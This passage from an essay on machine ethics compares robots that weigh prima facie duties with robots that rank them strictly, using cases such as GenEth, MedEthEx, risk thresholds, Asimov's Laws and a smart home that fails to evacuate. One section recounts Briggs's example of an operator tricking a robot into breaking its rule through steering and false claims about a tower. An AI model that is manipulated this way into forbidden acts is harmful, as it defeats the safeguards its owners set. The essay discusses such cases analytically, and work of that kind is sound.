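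| 5. Speeding heavily for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle so general that it makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the lower bounds on the differences until the principle no longer covers any negative case. After the first case, one bound is enough: an action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on autonomy. The second case doesn't fit, because taking control is right there even though it is 2 points worse on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds an alternative clause for actions that are better at keeping the car in its lane, and tightens the original clause. The hospital case introduces two new duties, but the existing clauses already cover it. The bale of hay needs a wider scale for collisions and harm, and a third clause. After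 all six cases, an action is preferable if at least one of the following holds:

- It is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point better on the speed limit and at most 1 point worse on preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

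The fourth clause lets the car take control from a reckless driver but not from the one on the way to hospital, because taking control in the hospital case is 2 points worse on preventing harm.

GenEth generalizes broadly from the six cases wherever none of them contradicts the result. Suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit for no special reason, and that this scores −1 on speed, as it does in the hospital case. Taking control is then 2 points better on speed and no worse on harm, so by the fourth clause the car should take over. Many drivers would object, but none of the six cases rules it out. For some pairs of actions, the principle even makes each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that the principle doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system would meet, and they expect further cases to refine it.

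They chose inductive logic programming over statistical methods mainly because it can learn from very few examples, which suits a field with few agreed verdicts, and because it produces clauses that people can read and trace back to the cases they were learned from.

A robot with more than two options can use such a principle to sort them and then perform the best one. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes an eldercare robot with seven duties that chooses between six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, engaging the patient, giving a warning, notifying someone, and looking for a task. In the example, adding up the duty scores without weights would leave charging, reminding and looking for a task tied at −1. Using the learned principle, the robot chooses reminding, the only action that scores positively on honouring commitments.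 Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report using the method in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

### Do ethicists agree with the program?

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with their ethical Turing test, which had 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's.

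That figure overstates the evidence for the learning method. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the result is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and individual scores range from 75% to 89%. Also, 60% of the questions were cases that the program had trained on. Agreement on those shows only that other ethicists share the verdicts the program was given. Only the other 11 or so questions tested whether it could extend those verdicts to new cases.

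On each of the 28 questions, most of the ethicists agreed with the program, and on 17 they all did. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind, which is the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. The Andersons had chosen medical ethics for that program partly because they expected more agreement there than in other fields. The result suggests that extending the approach to the rest of clinical ethics could be difficult. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm that advises on a range of medical dilemmas.

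### Weighing inside a trained network

A neural network can learn to weigh considerations without a list of duties or clauses. Anderson and Anderson cite the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who in 2006 trained a network to classify acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, based on their motives and consequences. The network gave plausible verdicts on many cases that were not in its training data. The strengths of its connections together encoded whatever it had learned about how motives bear on killing.

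Guarini used the network to examine particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. A network that classifies cases correctly without any stated rule seems to support that view. *Rules*, a philosophical essay that draws on computational neuroscience, leans towards this view. It argues that no living creature could pick out the relevant rules from a huge stock and apply them in real time, and looks to neural networks for another account of moral knowledge. But Guarini concluded that networks couldn't fully account for moral judgement. A person who doubts an earlier verdict often needs to identify what makes two similar cases morally different, and this seems to require stated principles. In a later work, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini suggests that when people try to say how cases are alike, they use standards short and simple enough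 to survey. Ross's duties could serve as such standards.

Present-day language models are far larger networks, and they can both classify a dilemma and discuss it. *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar*, from The Hastings Center, describes giving an AI program a case in which a patient refuses a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds, the program named the principles in conflict, set out the strengths and weaknesses of favouring each, and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to make the decision. That recommendation is close to what MedEthEx learned, but nobody had to score the case or limit the program to one kind of dilemma.

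The same flexibility may make it harder to treat some considerations as fixed requirements instead of weighing them against others. A BMJ blog post reports that ChatGPT made only one error in a set of scenarios about honesty. It failed to recognize that a requirement was mandatory, and it corrected its answer when the tester pointed this out. A system that treats every consideration as negotiable would make this kind of mistake, though a single error can't establish that this was the cause.

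### Objections to the Andersons' method

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions as training data. An intuition is not an argument, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions.

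Hooker and Kim also question how the method scores autonomy. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh the gain. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the wrong done to the manager should depend on how many people profit from it.

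In a weighted sum, small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss of autonomy. This is a serious problem for weighted sums but less so for a principle made of clauses. The first MedEthEx clause sets no limit on how much the other duties may lose, so a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case however many people would benefit from the other action. The problem returns when somebody assigns the scores, because Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into one level for each duty, without giving a general formula.

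Hooker and Kim's most damaging example concerns a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make them more comfortable. The Andersons score notifying the overseer as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, because notifying the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but Hooker and Kim hold that autonomy protects a person's plans of action, not every preference. Someone who thinks patients should control who learns about their choices will reject this narrow definition. If it is adopted, notifying a nurse scores 0 on autonomy instead of −2, and the care robot with equal weights calls the nurse even about the minor dose.

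They propose testing the reasons for an action instead of relying on intuitions. The reasons must still make sense if everyone who has them acts in the same way, and the action must not interfere with other people's coherent plans. Among the actions that pass both tests, the machine should choose one that the programmer can rationally believe does the most good. If patients would lose some privileges when the overseer is notified, for example, a home could still notify the overseer about those who had given informed consent to this on admission. The proposal resembles a ranking, since doing good counts only among actions that pass both tests. It still relies on human judgement about facts and about what is rational to believe.

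Lucas and Comstock argue in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that a machine may eventually need only one duty, to bring about a good enough level of expected welfare for everyone affected. HedonMed, the agent they imagine, would respect autonomy because people are happier when they control their own lives, but on rare occasions it would override a fully autonomous refusal. Its starting values would be similar to EthEl's because both have to begin with expert judgements, but later calculations could overturn them. When it lacked time or information, it would fall back on rules of thumb.

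Their account of EthEl wrongly describes it as adding up the scores for each action and choosing the larger total, and this mistake matters for comparing the designs. In the case of the religious patient and the antibiotic, this method would favor trying again, with a total of 3, over accepting, with −2. That is the opposite of the verdict the principle was trained to produce.

The Andersons had already built a machine with a single duty. Anderson and colleagues describe this program, JEREMY, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It estimates the pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, multiplies it by its likelihood, and adds up the results. They moved on from this design because most ethicists believe such a theory can justify violating one person's rights for the benefit of others. Lucas and Comstock would not accept this as a refutation, since they deny that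 intuitions should overrule a well-supported theory in the long run. Because the dispute is about what counts as evidence in ethics, testing for agreement with ethicists cannot settle it.

All these critics can point out that ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. Where the ethics is not agreed, the Andersons recommend keeping humans in the loop, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) answer in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and that holding machines back gives up the good they could do. The Andersons' advice is also awkward for the care robot, because handing the decision to a human means notifying a nurse, and whether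 the robot should do that is the question in dispute.

### Explicit and hidden weighing

A machine weighs duties explicitly if someone can read in its program or stored principle how much of one duty outweighs how much of another. The weighted sum and GenEth's clauses are both explicit in this sense, even though a learning program wrote the clauses. The weighing is hidden if the trade-off exists only in a network's trained connections and people have to infer it from the network's behaviour, as with Guarini's network and today's language models. A language model can write out its reasons, but that text is another output of the same network and may not describe how the model reached its verdict. The complaint that weighing is opaque therefore applies much more directly to networks than to the Andersons' machines.

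Explicit weighing can still depend on hidden judgements about what scores to assign. In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal gets one more point than a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and this point can determine whether a doctor argues with a dying patient or leaves them alone. A health worker judges whether the refusal is fully autonomous and answers the program's questions accordingly. A robot that had to judge this from a conversation would probably use a trained language model, and its readable clauses would then operate on a number that nobody could fully explain. Ranking the duties instead of weighing them wouldn't avoid this problem, because the robot would still need that number.

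## Dilemmas: what strict ranking costs and what mixed designs recover

People who want machines to rank their duties often concede that weighing gives better verdicts in dilemmas. Four objections to ranking explain why. A tiny harm at the top of the order counts for more than any amount of good further down. A ranking can't settle a conflict within one duty. Almost every act carries some risk of breaking the top rule. And the designer may have chosen the wrong order. The objection about risk is the most serious, while the one about conflicts within a duty also applies to machines that weigh their duties.

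### Small harms at the top

If preventing harm ranks first, the care robot calls a nurse even about the minor dose, however much is at stake under lower-ranked duties. Suppose the nurse would otherwise spend the hour cheering up 20 lonely residents. The robot still calls her, because preventing a slight harm to one patient outranks doing good for the 20 residents.

The same thing can happen in a recent design. *Formal Raising* lets the designer mark a rule as hard, and its program then rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if some other action breaks none. Hard rules therefore take priority even over protecting life, which is at the top of the ordinary ranking. The paper's example of a hard rule is non-discrimination, and its worked case weighs that rule against a minor inconvenience, which makes the verdict look easy. But the program would also reject the discriminatory act if it were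 the only way to save somebody's life.

The best reply is to put only serious matters at the top of the ranking. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) discusses the principle that no number of mild headaches can outweigh the life of one innocent person. Many people accept this ranking because what it puts first is not trivial. Similarly, the two highest ordinary rules in *Formal Raising* cover only substantial danger to life and serious physical harm. A floor on the harm score also keeps minor harms out of the top position.

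A floor on harm scores still creates a sharp cutoff. If the floor is 0, an option that scores −0.1 on harm loses to one that scores 0, however much better it is for the patient's autonomy. A designer can try to put the cutoff where few real cases fall. Weighted sums have the opposite fault. If every headache adds the same amount to the total, enough headaches will outweigh a life, just as enough shareholders' profits could outweigh an innocent manager's freedom in Hooker and Kim's example.

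### Two people, one rule

Suppose two residents fall at the same moment in different rooms, and the care robot can reach only one in time. (Roboticists have staged this kind of dilemma with real machines.) The duty to prevent harm applies equally to both residents, so its rank doesn't determine which one the robot should help.

The philosophy paper *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* uses two versions of the trolley problem to show when ranking duties settles a dilemma. In one, a bystander on a footbridge could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path. The paper's Kantian theory ranks duties the law may enforce, such as not killing, above those it may not enforce, such as giving aid, so the bystander must not push. In the other, the trolley's driver has to steer towards either five people or one. The duty not to kill applies on both tracks, so the ranking doesn't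 settle which way to steer.

About 90% of people in experiments say they would steer towards one person rather than a larger group. The paper questions whether justice allows this, since the person on that track could complain of being wronged in either case. It proposes that the law settle such conflicts, because a state can't justly enforce two duties that nobody can fulfil together. That moves the decision from the engineer to the legislature, but someone still has to decide whether the number of people harmed matters.

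A more practical reply is to score how badly each option breaks the rule, as rulebooks do. The robot then goes to the resident in more danger. But the designer has to decide how to combine severity, likelihood and the number of people into one score, so the duty itself still involves some weighing.

A designer can avoid this by recording only whether an action breaks a rule, but the results can be strange. The program in *Formal Raising* does this and counts the broken rules at each level of priority. Two actions that endanger life tie at the top level, even if one endangers five people and the other endangers one. The program then chooses between them at the next level where they differ. If that level concerns truthfulness, it chooses telling the truth and endangering five people over lying and endangering one. Drechsler and Plump, who designed the program, call the scheme intentionally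 simple and suggest that later versions could measure risk.

When two options break exactly the same rules, their program reports that the rules don't determine a choice. A person can then choose, or the designer can add a rule. This is better than presenting an arbitrary choice as an ethical verdict, but it does little to help two residents who are both on the floor. A machine that weighs duties has the same problem, because two residents in equal danger produce equal totals. Either machine needs a tie-breaker, such as going to the nearer resident.

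### When every act is a risk

Rankings look simplest when the machine knows what each action will lead to. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolute moral rules run into trouble when it doesn't. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to any theory on which one consideration outranks any quantity of another. Suppose a rule absolutely forbids harming a person, and an action has some probability of doing so. There are three ways to read the rule:

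- It forbids any action with a probability above zero. This rules out almost everything, since almost any action could conceivably harm somebody.
- It forbids only actions that are certain to cause harm. The rule then almost never applies.
- It forbids actions whose probability of harm exceeds a limit.

The first reading would not paralyse a machine that ranks its options, because such a machine always picks one. It would choose whichever option carries the least risk, even if it had to neglect its other duties. Martin Smith gives the example of a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. Somebody who strictly ranks lives above headaches has to stay at home, however many friends need painkillers.

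Giving life an infinite weight is worse than using a strict ranking, which can at least distinguish a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient from one with a 1% chance. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so an infinite weight would give both medicines the same score.

The remaining option is to set a limit on the risk of harm. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the care robot considers two unrelated actions that each have a 0.6% chance of harming someone. The limit allows either action. But the chance that at least one of them causes harm is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so the limit forbids doing both. Huemer finds this paradoxical because neither action affects the other. Allowing each action but not both would make sense if they interacted, as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off.

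A stricter limit on single actions only delays the problem. If the robot accepts a 0.001% risk each time, the combined risk still reaches about 1% after 1,000 actions, or ten days at 100 such actions a day. Huemer makes the same point about criminal courts, which will almost certainly punish some innocent people if they try millions, unless the standard of proof is absurdly high.

Defenders of limits have several replies. One is to treat the limit as a budget for the running total of risk. The robot's options then depend on what it has already done, so it might refuse one resident in the evening the help it gave another in the morning. In Huemer's jury example, one jury might convict at 95% certainty, while another would need 99% because it had already convicted somebody who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

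Another reply is to limit the risk to each person, so that the robot may perform both actions if they endanger different residents. Huemer answers with a wartime example in which a 10% limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. But the same limit allows a soldier to pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, since nobody's risk exceeds 10%. A designer could add a limit on total deaths, but then the original paradox returns.

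Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends limits on risk by judging each choice separately, without scoring the combined risk of a pair of choices. He tests this on a case from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. Each may be a murderer, whom it would be right to shoot, or unaware of the danger, in which case shooting is absolutely forbidden. If each skier's chance of innocence is just under the limit, Tarsney's rule permits both shots.

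But suppose the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney says this still involves two choices if the marksman could also have shot them separately. If the marksman can only hit both or neither, there is one choice, and its risk exceeds the limit. So whether the shot is permissible depends on whether the marksman could have shot the skiers separately, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback. The care robot with a tolerance band had a similar fault, because its choice changed when it lost an option it wasn't going to take.

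It can also seem arbitrary to set a limit at 1% rather than 0.9%. Tarsney derives one limit from a principle that almost everyone accepts. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a match. If promises are absolute, the possible results, from best to worst, are keeping a real promise, enjoying the match when you made no promise, painting when you made no promise, and breaking a real promise. If the probability that you promised is at least 50%, you should paint, because for each result on that list, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the match of doing that well or better, and for some results a better chance. This argument doesn't work below 50%, so the much stricter limits needed for safety require some other justification. Tarsney agrees that a judge, for example, shouldn't ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent.

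A limit can even lead to different decisions depending on how someone lists the possible outcomes. Martin Smith considers a proposal, developed by Chad Lee-Stronach in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), to ignore very small risks and then rank as usual. Suppose an agent may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. A pile holds 10 million pills, of which ten are deadly and the rest cure headaches. The chance that a pill from the pile is deadly is 1 in a million, which is above the limit, so the agent must not hand one over. But if the agent's model lists each deadly pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the agent ignores all ten and may hand over a pill. If the model also lists every harmless pill separately, all the outcomes fall below the limit and the agent has none left to consider.

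Smith's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, but picking a deadly pill at random from a pile would not, whatever the odds. Dividing up the outcomes then makes no difference. But the remedy treats equal risks differently. The agent may take the drive, with its 1 in 10 million risk, but may not hand over a pill from a pile that has one deadly pill and carries the same risk. A robot would also have to estimate how abnormal each event is, not just how probable.

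Weighing deals with risk more simply. Huemer suggests that if certain harm counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W, and he names Ross's theory as one that can take this approach. If W is 1,000, a 0.6% risk counts 6 units against each action. If each also does 7 units of good, the robot may perform either or both. However, a large enough benefit can then justify any risk, and even a certain harm. Huemer accepts this, since very important duties can still have very large weights.

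### The wrong order

Asimov's own story *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) counts against his Laws. In it, human bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The Second Law requires the robot to obey, and it can't defend itself without harming the bullies, which the First Law forbids. The Third Law, self-preservation, ranks last, so it can't override the order. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, uses the story to show that the Laws are unsuitable, then proposes that robots balance prima facie duties instead.

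Susan Leigh Anderson (2007), in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics*, argues that the Laws are unsatisfactory whatever moral status the robot has. A sceptic might object that a robot is only property, so destroying it wrongs nobody except perhaps its owner. Anderson holds that even if a robot has no rights, people have a reason to treat it respectfully because of what they owe to each other. Kant took a similar view of animals.

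The story discredits only one ranking of duties, and a designer can change it. Putting self-preservation above obedience would save the robot from the bullies, but it would also let a robot refuse any dangerous errand, and Speedy would have had no reason to go near the selenium pool. A better repair is to keep the ranking and rewrite the Second Law so that it covers only orders from people who have the authority to give them and a legitimate purpose. The bullies' order would then not bind the robot. But deciding whether a purpose is legitimate may itself involve weighing what the order achieves against what it destroys.

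Weights can also be wrong, but a range of moderate weights gave the care robot sensible verdicts on both doses, while no strict order of its three duties did. If the more serious of two duties varies from case to case, any fixed order will sometimes be wrong.

### What shows that weighing does better?

These arguments show that weighing can respond to the size of the stakes and to risk in ways that a strict ranking can't, but not that weighing machines give better verdicts in dilemmas. Showing that would require an independent standard for a good verdict.

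The Andersons judge a machine by whether it agrees with ethicists, and GenEth did fairly well on that test. But the test did not compare GenEth with a ranked machine. It also can't cover the hardest cases, because the Andersons, in Scientific American, would not let machines decide alone where ethicists disagree, and Susan Leigh Anderson allows that experts might never agree on some dilemmas. Leaving those dilemmas to people may be sensible, but the method's success on other cases is not evidence that it handles these well.

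Even where ethicists agree, a ranking can sometimes match the learned principle exactly. MedEthEx deals with 18 possible cases in which a patient refuses treatment. The following ranking of four rules gives the same verdict in every one:

1. Don't challenge a fully autonomous refusal.
2. Don't allow any harm.
3. Don't lose a large benefit.
4. Don't challenge a refusal.

The first rule requires the health worker to accept the patient's refusal in the nine cases where it is fully autonomous. Of the other nine, six involve some harm, so the second rule requires a challenge. One involves no harm but a large benefit, so the third rule also requires a challenge. In the last two, the fourth rule requires the health worker to accept. No set of positive fixed weights can produce all these decisions on the Andersons' scale, since none fits even their training cases.

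This ranking works because it splits autonomy into two rules and ignores small benefits. It is easy to write once the verdicts are known. The Andersons' program worked out the verdicts from only four cases, but that achievement is due to learning from cases, not to weighing itself. A ranking that covers more duties and more kinds of dilemma might need many more rules.

Public opinion is not obviously a better standard than expert agreement. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* discusses an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most preferred to save five people over one, but most also preferred to save people of high status over people of low status, and fit people over overweight ones. A machine that had learned to weigh lives from these answers would be hard to defend, even though its choices would match the majority's.

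### Limits with weighing inside them

Some designers combine the two methods by setting a few absolute limits and letting the machine weigh whatever those limits leave open. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives a formal version called Filtered Maximization. It removes every act that does too badly on duty, after accounting for the probabilities, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value.

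This kind of design can answer most of the objections to strict ranking. If the limits cover only grave wrongs, trivial harms don't override everything else. If the limits only forbid actions, they can't conflict as long as the machine always has the option of doing nothing. Asimov's First Law lacks this advantage because it also forbids harm through inaction. Risk remains a problem. If a filter removes acts with an expected duty score below −10, two acts that score −6 can each pass, even though the two combined would fail, as in Huemer's paradox.

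Software agents already use this structure. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a language-model agent that can send email only to addresses on a fixed list. The agent's software scores each message to those addresses for risk and compares the score with set thresholds, but no score can override the list. Brady ran a single copy of the system for 23 days, which provides little evidence of how well the combination works in general.

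Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) compare designs more directly in *Moral Rebel Agents*. They tested five designs on the same 1,000 random scenarios, each simulating a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five people in need of help. A user assigned the vehicle one person to rescue, and each person could be saved only if the vehicle reached them within 45 units of time. Parts of the grid were danger zones, which a rule prohibited the vehicle from entering. In the version below, entering a danger zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

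| Design | Keeps out of danger zones | Makes detours for other people | Rescues the assigned person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows its assignment only | No | No | 100% |
| Weighs outcomes | No | Yes | 63.3% |
| Obeys the limit | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Weighs outcomes within the limit | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Also protects its assignment | Yes | Only if it can still save the assigned person | 81.1% |

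Vehicles that obeyed the limit and protected their assignment failed to rescue the assigned person in almost 19% of scenarios, while a vehicle that ignored the limit always succeeded. The danger zones covered at most a fifth of the grid, so most of those not rescued were probably inside one. This illustrates the objection about small harms at the top of a ranking, because a rule that had no practical benefit in this version took priority over a life. When danger zones did slow the vehicle down, the one that obeyed the limit did better, saving the assigned person in 81.3% of scenarios, compared with 72.6% for the one that only followed its assignment.

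The design that also protected its assignment rescued more people in total, an average of 1.54 per scenario against 1.36 for the design that weighed freely within the limit. The extra restriction probably helped because the weighing was short-sighted. The vehicle earned 50 points as soon as it picked somebody up, and it looked no further ahead than the moment after the pick-up, so it could fail to account for the assigned person dying later because of the detour. A vehicle that planned further ahead might not need the restriction. The experiment therefore suggests that a fixed priority can make up for poor weighing, but it doesn't test ranking against good weighing.

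Another mixed design changes the ranking to suit the context, as when an ambulance on duty puts progress above the rules on road use. This responds to the objection that the order may be wrong. *Formal Raising* accepts that a single fixed order may be too rigid, and that machines may need priorities that depend on context. The care robot could rank autonomy first for minor doses and preventing harm first for vital ones, so that it accepts the refusal of the minor dose and calls a nurse about the vital one. But something has to determine which context applies, and a mistake there reverses the whole order. By contrast, a small error in a weighted sum usually shifts the totals slightly and often leaves the verdict unchanged.

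Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude language models to behave, describes a similar trade-off between rules and judgement. It says that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to rely on judgement in a wide range of situations, and keeps what it calls hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviours. A passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives a further reason for these constraints and for the accompanying priority on safety, which is that the company worries its efforts to give Claude good enough values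 will fail. On this reasoning, a constraint only has to give better verdicts than the judgement the model turns out to have, even if good judgement would do better still.

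## Predictability: who can foresee the verdict, and from what

Anthropic's constitution counts predictability among the advantages of clear rules, and so do most people who want machines to rank their duties. The word can mean at least three things, and a machine can have one of them without the others:

- Repeatability: the machine gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.
- Stability: a small change in the facts doesn't flip the verdict.
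- Foreseeability: a person who knows the rules can tell in advance what the machine will do.

### Same input, same output

A fixed weighted sum is as repeatable as a ranking. With equal weights, the care robot reminds the patient about the minor dose every time.

Repeatability fails for reasons that have little to do with ranking or weighing. A planner that stops when its time runs out may return a different path on a slower computer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppliers also replace their models. Harvard Law School describes an experiment in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the interpretation of words to 16 commercial models, using more than 800,000 queries. Chen concluded that the answers were inconsistent over time, so a model's answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable might change within months.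 A nursing home that relied on such a model could get different verdicts even if it hadn't changed its rules.

### Small changes in the facts

To compare the stability of the designs, let *t* be the importance of the patient's dose, from 0 (minor) to 1 (vital), and let each score vary linearly between its values in the two tables. On preventing harm, accepting the refusal then scores −1 − *t*, reminding scores −*t*, and notifying a nurse scores 1 + *t*. The scores for doing good are the same, and the autonomy scores stay at 2, 1 and −2.

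| Design | What the robot does as *t* rises from 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Strict ranking, preventing harm first | Notifies a nurse throughout |
| Same ranking, harm score of 0 is good enough | Reminds at exactly 0, notifies above it |
| Same ranking, harm score of −0.5 is good enough | Reminds up to 0.5, then notifies |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Reminds up to 0.25, then notifies |

The strict ranking is the most stable here because its verdict does not depend on *t*, which is also why it calls a nurse about a trivial pill. Any design that responds to the stakes has to change its verdict at some point. The floor of 0 gave sensible verdicts in both of the original tables, but the minor dose is right at the point where the verdict changes, so overestimating its importance by a hundredth turns a reminder into a call to the nurse.

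Strict rankings can be unstable too, when two options nearly tie on the top duty.

A weighted sum changes its verdict where two totals are equal, so near that point both verdicts are about equally good by its own standard. A floor takes effect when one score crosses a line, whatever the other scores are. With a floor of 0 and *t* at 0.01, the robot gives up three points of autonomy because the reminder falls a hundredth short on harm. But people can find out where a floor is. If the home publishes it in units that anyone can check, such as hours since the missed dose, the residents know when the robot's behaviour will change. The switch at 0.25 isn't written anywhere in the weighing program, so somebody has to solve 1 − 2*t* = 2*t* to find it.

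### What a forecaster has to know

The argument that machines with ranked rules are predictable has three premises. The rules are few, so a person can remember them. Their order is public, so everyone knows which rule takes priority. And their terms apply clearly, so the rules a person thinks a situation involves are the ones the machine applies.

The real advantage of ranking is that a forecaster needs to know very little. A forecaster can predict what a strictly ranked care robot will do about the pill just by knowing which option best prevents harm, but generally needs the weights and all nine scores to predict the result of the weighted sum.

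Asimov's Laws are a short list of ranked rules, but Censi and colleagues thought a self-driving car would need about 200. Brevity also isn't unique to ranking, since a sum of three duties is as short as a ranking of three.

The order of duties can be public while the floor, which is just as important, stays hidden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) calls an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The paper covers predictions from past behaviour, but the distinction also works for predictions from published rules. A resident who knows the order of the care robot's duties but not the floor can't rule out any of its three options for either dose, so the robot isn't even weakly predictable to that person.

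In Asimov's *Runaround*, the Three Laws are not strictly ranked. Their published order describes only which Law usually wins. Someone who had read only the Laws could not foresee that the robot Speedy would circle the selenium pool, because that depends on how strong two of the Laws are and how thick the gas is.

The engineers predict better once they consider how strongly each Law acts on Speedy. They throw chemicals that give off more of the dangerous gas, correctly expecting the stronger Third Law potential to drive Speedy away from the pool. But they don't foresee that, as the gas drifts off, Speedy will move forward again and settle at a new point of balance. Laws that balance against each other in this way are a problem for anyone who cites them as a model of strict priority, though the story isn't evidence about real robots.

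The premise about clear terms can fail even with a single rule. People also disagree about what counts as harm, but a rule can fail without that dispute. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot that must not knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else. The robot refuses an order to knock it down, but if the operator steers the robot in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down. After the programmer fixes this, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, or that the owner has given the tower away.

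Briggs then imagines a robot that stops believing its operator after any forbidden order. This robot resists the tricks, but an honest user who has mixed up the towers can no longer correct the mistake. With only one rule, the robot has nothing to rank or weigh. In all these cases, a forecaster doesn't know what the robot believes, and a robot that weighed its duties would be open to the same tricks.

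### The house that would not evacuate

Even when rules are few, public and clear, someone still has to work out what they imply. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home program whose developers were surprised by what its rules implied.

The program follows the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and concerns acts that have both good and bad consequences. It permits an act only if the act meets five conditions:

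1. The act itself isn't bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones overall.

It is night, and the house is on fire. The program can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. In its model of cause and effect, people can see when the lights are on. If they can see and the program attempts an evacuation, they leave, which makes them safe. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10. They gave the lights being on a value of −1 because lighting uses resources.

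The developers expected the program to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, but it rejected the plan. To find out whether one thing is the means to another, the program removes the supposed cause from its model and checks whether the effect disappears. Without the lights, people can't see, so they don't leave, so they aren't safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety. Since they have a negative value, a bad consequence is the means to a good one, and the fourth condition forbids the whole plan even though its total value is 9.

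Dennis and Fisher admit that they hadn't fully grasped the conditions, and think many people would have missed the problem. They don't mention that the plan also breaks the second condition in the simplified model they print. It does so because the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence of turning them on, and that consequence has a negative value.

The developers couldn't at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards recording the use of resources as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then have no cost in the model, and using electricity doesn't help anyone escape. This would remove both obstacles without changing any of the five rules or any fact about the house. To forecast whether the house would evacuate, a resident would have to know where in the model the programmer had put a cost of 1.

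The five conditions are not a ranking, so the case counts against readable rules in general rather than ranking in particular. But the fourth condition works like the top rule in a strict ranking, because it lets a loss of 1 override a gain of 10. Adding the same numbers gives 9 for turning on the lights and evacuating, 0 for evacuating in the dark or doing nothing, and −1 for only turning on the lights. The weighing program would therefore have evacuated the house, as practically everyone would have expected.

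### Rules and standards in court

Legal scholars have long debated foreseeability. They call a speed limit of 90 km/h a rule and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the difference is one of timing, since lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court settles what a standard required afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but it saves everyone who has to follow it from guessing what a court will decide, so it is worth the effort for situations that come up often.

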